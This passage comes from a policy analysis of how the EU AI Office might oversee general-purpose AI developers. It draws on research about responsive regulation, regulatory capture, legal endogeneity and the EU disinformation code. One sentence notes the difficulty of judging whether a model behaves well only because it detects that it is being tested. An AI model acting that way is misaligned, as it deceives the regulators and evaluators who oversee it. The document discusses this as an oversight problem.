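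The UK's Financial Conduct Authority has tried a different approach, AI Live Testing, in which it works with financial firms as they introduce AI systems for real customers. The first group, announced in December 2025, included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The firms remain responsible for following the authority's rules, and mainly benefit from being able to discuss problems with officials while the system is in use. This suits a changing product better than a no-action letter, since nobody has to describe the final version in advance. However, other firms learn only what the authority decides to publish, and officials who have helped a firm develop its system may find it awkward to penalise the firm later.

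The AI Act contains a similar scheme. National authorities must set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can develop and test AI systems under supervision. A participant that keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith is exempt from administrative fines under the Act, but remains liable for any damage it causes. The sandboxes are for AI systems, such as a recruitment tool or a medical assistant. A provider could therefore test a product built on its model, but could not use the sandbox to settle whether the model itself meets Article 55.

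## What research on other industries says about negotiated rules

Officials who help a company work out what the law requires may later find it hard to punish that company, but they may also learn things they would not have learned through any formal procedure. Decades before the AI Act, scholars of regulation were already debating which effect matters more, mostly with evidence from employers, banks, polluters and online platforms. Both sides have coherent arguments, and they agree on more than their conclusions suggest.

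### The argument for dialogue

Black (2002), in *Regulatory Conversations*, studied the exchanges between everyone involved in a field of regulation. She argues that regulation is largely communication. The words of a rule do not settle how it applies, so the people who use it have to develop a shared understanding of it. The Signatory Taskforce's discussion of marginal-risk clauses was a conversation of this kind.

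A conversation does not give a company any reason to be honest. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) deals with that problem by combining talk with sanctions and outside scrutiny. Together, these works support an argument with five premises:

1. Companies know more than officials about their products and about what precautions would cost.
2. A detailed rule for a new technology would probably be wrong, so an open duty gives both sides time to learn.
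3. Companies share what they know if officials treat honest mistakes more gently than evasion.
4. They keep to what they agreed if the regulator can detect evasion and respond with increasingly severe sanctions.
5. Outsiders see enough of the process to object if the regulator becomes too lenient.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, accepts it but draws the opposite conclusion. He argues that lawmakers cannot gather the knowledge they would need to regulate AI well, and should mostly leave it to general law on harm, contracts and fraud. He also warns that informal guidance can displace proper rulemaking and make officials less accountable. But courts usually act after the damage is done, so his alternative is poorly suited to a model that helps someone make a weapon.

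Ayres and Braithwaite picture the sanctions as a pyramid. A regulator begins at the bottom with persuasion, then moves up through warnings and civil penalties to criminal charges and the loss of a licence. It moves up only when the company resists, and back down when the company cooperates. Most cases should end with persuasion, because companies know about the severe penalties at the top. The AI Office's powers escalate similarly, from informal talks to information requests, and then to fines and the withdrawal of a model.

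The strategy depends heavily on detection, as an example with invented figures shows. Honest compliance is worth €3 million a year to a company, and cheating is worth €5 million a year until the regulator notices. The regulator then supervises the company so strictly that its business is worth only €1 million a year. Each year there is a 90% chance that the business continues for another. Honesty is therefore worth 3 / (1 − 0.9) = €30 million in total. If the regulator detects cheating with probability p each year, the value of cheating, V, is

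V = 5 + 0.9 × [p × 10 + (1 − p) × V]

where 10 is the total value of the business after detection. If p is 5%, cheating is worth €37.6 million and the company does better by cheating. If p is 20%, cheating is worth only €24.3 million. The break-even point is about 11%, and a fine of €20 million on detection would halve it to 5.6%. Large fines can thus make up for some weakness in detection, but a regulator that never checks what companies tell it has no credible threat, whatever the maximum fine.

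To keep companies from winning over the regulator, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a public-interest group to take part as a third party. The group would get all the information the regulator has, a seat in the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to take the company to court. Because companies could win over the group too, they wanted other groups to be able to compete for its place. No group has anything like this role under the AI Act, not even the civil society members of the Advisory Forum.

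### How compliance can change the law

The sociologist Lauren Edelman proposed a rival theory, legal endogeneity, in which the content of a law comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to govern. Her main example is the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but did not specify what employers had to do to prevent it.

Employers responded to the vague duty by creating visible structures, such as anti-discrimination policies, complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. As more employers adopted them, these structures came to look like the normal way to comply, and employment lawyers assured clients that they offered protection. Many had little effect on how managers treated people. Some equal opportunity officers, for instance, had no authority to change a decision. Employers' lawyers then presented the structures in court as evidence of fair treatment,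 and judges began to accept them. Employers could then win cases with ineffective procedures, so they had less reason to pay for better ones.

Nobody has to lobby, lie or intend any harm for this to happen. The human resources manager may sincerely believe in the complaint procedure, and so may the judge. Edelman's theory predicts that when companies and officials come to share an understanding of a vague duty, it will tend to favour whatever companies find convenient. Supporters of dialogue see that shared understanding as the way to make the duty workable.

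The Code's presumption in favour of companies that adopt its listed management structure could create the same problem. An inspector who looks only at the organisation chart would not notice if the head of research ignored the chief risk officer's warnings.

### Judges and employers' procedures

Edelman, Krieger and colleagues (2011), in *When organizations rule*, tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly inferred fair treatment from the mere presence of such structures. This was most likely when the employee had little power, or when the legal theory in the case required judges to rule on something they could not observe.

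Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, used the same opinions to test whether this deference was associated with who won. Law students with at least 100 hours of training had coded how judges treated 45 types of structure. Judges "deferred" when they used a structure as evidence of fair treatment without examining whether it was adequate, or despite strong evidence that it was not. In *Leopold v. Baccarat*, for example, the employer's policy required a woman to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused. The court acknowledged the flaw but still counted the policy in the employer's favour.

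In the district courts, 20% to 30% of opinions involved deference in the 1970s and 1980s, rising to more than 35% by 1999. In the appeal courts, the share rose from zero before 1980 to almost 30% by the mid-1990s. Across the sample, judges deferred to structures about as often as they examined them.

Employees won at least part of their case in 43% of the opinions. In the statistical model, each structure a judge deferred to without examining it cut the odds of such a win by about two thirds. For an employee who started with a 43% chance, deference to one structure would reduce it to about 20%. If the judge examined the structure and found it adequate, the chance would be about 19%, so an unexamined structure helped the employer almost as much as an adequate one.

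The researchers could not rule out that judges decided for the employer first and cited the procedure afterwards. But the association held when they compared opinions by the same judge and when they accounted for judges' politics. Deference made the most difference in opinions by liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees, so sympathy with a law's aims apparently does not protect against accepting weak evidence of compliance.

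The finding does not apply directly to the AI Office. Judges in these cases usually had to infer an employer's motives from documents, while AI Office officials can ask for a model and test it. The officials are more like the judges when they assess whether a company's managers take risk seriously, or whether a model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested.

Some structures did work. Krieger and her co-authors cite earlier research in which agreements that held employers accountable for goals and timetables increased the number of women and minority managers, while diversity training and diversity evaluations did little. This favours the parts of the Code that require a result an inspector can check, such as encryption of the model's parameters. Other procedures should not all be dismissed as ineffective, though. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), a discussion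 of Edelman's later book on the theory, treats it as an open question when symbolic structures might be effective.

### What it takes to prove capture

Critics of negotiated rules often call the result regulatory capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people use the term far too readily. They define capture as regulation that is consistently or repeatedly directed away from the public interest and towards the industry's, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who alleges it should:

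- offer an account of the public interest that is specific enough for others to dispute
- show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
- show that the industry acted deliberately to bring this about, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift

Influence alone does not meet this standard. Suppose a developer tells the AI Office that a proposed test gives misleading results, and the Office drops the test. The developer wanted the change, asked for it and saves money. If the test was misleading, the public gains too, and the rules have not moved away from the public interest. Regulation can also benefit an industry by accident, or as a by-product of a policy that serves everyone.

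A company's motive is even weaker evidence of capture. Carpenter and Moss discuss a letter from 1892 in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, predicting that it would come to see things from the railways' point of view. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, though scholars have cited it ever since as evidence of capture.

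The hardest step is defining the public interest, since people disagree about it. In an essay for ProMarket, Carpenter suggests using the aims the legislature wrote into law. By that measure, the Code's energy exemption is the clearest departure from the AI Act, but nobody has shown that companies obtained it. The lobbying over the discrimination risk is on record, but the Act's own definition gives some support to the change.

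Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak from strong capture. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation or a completely new system. They also describe corrosive capture, in which companies get rules or enforcement weakened. Older theories focused on the opposite danger, that established firms would use strict rules to keep out competitors. Both could happen with AI, because a large developer could welcome an expensive procedure that a smaller rival cannot afford while resisting limits on how much risk it may take.

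Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that requiring intent may lead people to diagnose capture too rarely. Judges who accept a useless complaint procedure harm employees, but this is not capture if employers never set out to change the judges' minds. A regulator may therefore not be captured under this definition and still be enforcing a duty that companies have made meaningless.

Other researchers doubt that any test will settle such disputes. Coglianese, in *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture*, argues that what people see as capture depends on how they define it, what they value and what they assume would have happened otherwise. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application*, which draws on 41 rules and guidance documents from the US Food and Drug Administration, argues that people who lose a policy dispute are more likely to call the process captured. This gives equal reason to ask campaigners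 for evidence and to doubt companies that call a process fair after winning.

### What happens to comments on proposed rules

Public consultations are easier to study than private meetings, because US agencies normally publish both the proposed rule and the comments on it. In *A Bias Towards Business?*, Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that only business comments had an important influence on the final rules, and that this influence was greater when businesses submitted a larger share of the comments. Earlier studies had found little sign of a bias towards business.

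Later work also found large differences in participation. The law professor Richard Pierce summarises two studies in *Judicially Enforced Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking Systematically Biases Results in Favor of Regulated Firms*, published in The Regulatory Review. In 90 rulemakings on toxic substances by the US Environmental Protection Agency, regulated firms submitted most of the detailed comments, and most of the changes favoured them. During rulemaking under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, banks and their associations accounted for 93% of the meetings with officials. Groups on the other side sent short, general comments, which gave officials less they could use.

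None of these results meets Carpenter and Moss's standard, because a change that businesses requested can also improve a rule. A citation in an agency's reply also does not prove that a comment influenced the rule. Alexander Love studied 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came without any change to the binding text (reviewed in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). Love suggests that agencies mention comments partly to make their decisions easier to defend in court.

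Tran and her co-authors examined what commenters contribute to AI policy in particular. They collected 13,698 comments on 40 US federal proposals and requests for information about AI, then removed mass mailings and anything shorter than two pages. They used a language model to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664 comments. The table gives their estimates for a comment of typical length.

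| Commenter | Sources cited per comment | Research articles cited, compared with businesses |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times as many |
| Businesses | 4.0 | — |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times as many |
| Civil society organisations | 9.3 | 3.4 times as many |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times as many |

Business comments contained fewer sources than those of any other kind of organisation, which is not what we would expect if companies overwhelmed officials with technical literature. Businesses were also not clearly more likely than others to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters, including universities and civil society groups as well as companies, accounted for 55% of all self-citations. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

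Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies capture regulators through information. That conclusion is fair, but they counted citations, which leaves out the information that matters most for GPAI models, such as a developer's unpublished test results. They also did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and many of the proposals never led to a rule. They call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of source, but a group can do that and still select only what supports its case.

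Comments also arrive late in the process. Yackee (2014), in *The Politics of Ex Parte Lobbying*, looks at off-the-record conversations before an agency publishes a proposal. Lobbyists may use these conversations to shape the text or keep a subject off the agenda. Researchers who compare a proposal with the final rule cannot see that influence. The problem is greater for the Code because its final months of drafting left almost no public record.

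### The EU's code on disinformation

The closest precedent for the Code had almost no legal backing when it began. In 2018 Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla, together with advertising associations, signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation. They promised to act on advertising revenue, political advertisements, fake accounts, information for users and access for researchers. Each company decided how to carry out its promises and reported on its own compliance. Microsoft joined in 2019 and TikTok in 2020.

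Media organisations, fact-checkers and academics on an advisory panel had objected before anyone signed the code. They wrote that it contained no meaningful commitments or measurable objectives, so nobody could monitor it. The Commission's own assessment in September 2020 largely supported their objections. The Commission found that companies applied the code inconsistently across platforms and countries, key terms had no common definition, and there were no proper indicators for judging results.

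The revision went much further. In December 2020 the Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA), which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks and allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In May 2021 it published guidance on what a stronger code should contain. The new version, published in June 2022, had 34 signatories, 44 commitments and 128 specific measures. Large platforms had to report every six months with country-level data. Fact-checkers and civil society groups could also sign, and took part in a permanent task force chaired by the Commission. This fits Ayres and Braithwaite's view that companies agree to more when they face a credible threat of sanctions.

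However, each signatory chose which commitments and measures to accept. When the first reports under the new code came out in February 2023, the Commission criticised Twitter's report for lacking data. Twitter, by then owned by Elon Musk, left the code in May, three months before its duties under the DSA began. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, replied that the legal obligations would remain.

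In January 2025 the remaining signatories applied to have the code recognised under the DSA. Recognition would make it a benchmark for judging whether large platforms had dealt with disinformation, and independent auditors would check every year whether companies kept the commitments they had accepted. Before recognition, several companies shortened their lists of commitments. The non-profit Democracy Reporting International compared the 2022 and 2025 lists and found that the large platforms had dropped nearly a third of the measures, with the deepest cuts in support for fact-checking.

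Google withdrew from the fact-checking commitments and told the Commission it would not build fact-checks into its search results or YouTube. It also dropped commitments on political advertising, which it had already decided to stop carrying in the EU. TikTok made its fact-checking commitment depend on other platforms doing the same, a condition similar to the marginal-risk clauses in AI companies' safety frameworks. The Commission and the national regulators still endorsed the code in February 2025, and it took effect as a code of conduct under the DSA on 1 July.

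The companies may have withdrawn because they expected audits, since they could not fail an audit on fact-checking if they had made no commitments on it. Other reasons are possible. Meta had announced in early January that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, where the political climate had turned against such work. Some of the abandoned promises may also have had little effect. Google had not been adding fact-checks in the way the code envisaged, so its withdrawal partly brought its promises into line with its practice.

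Companies that withdrew promises from the code kept the same legal duties. A platform that has dropped every measure on fact-checking must still reduce systemic risks under the DSA, and the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when deciding whether a company has broken the law. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million for misleading account verification, an inadequate archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The code covers advertising archives and data access, but the Commission could rely on the DSA itself. A case about fact-checking would be harder, because the DSA does not mention fact-checking and the code, which serves as a benchmark, no longer contains the promises that companies withdrew.

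Signatories of the GPAI Code have less freedom to choose their commitments, since they accept or reject whole chapters. They also signed when the Act's duties were already law. But a company can still leave, or press for weaker measures when the Code is revised, and both become more attractive as enforcement gets stricter. Outsiders had a better position under the disinformation code. Civil society groups were signatories and could read in public documents exactly which promises each platform had dropped. The groups could not stop the withdrawals, because they had a place in the negotiations but lacked the other two things Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for such groups, the regulator's information and the right to go to court.
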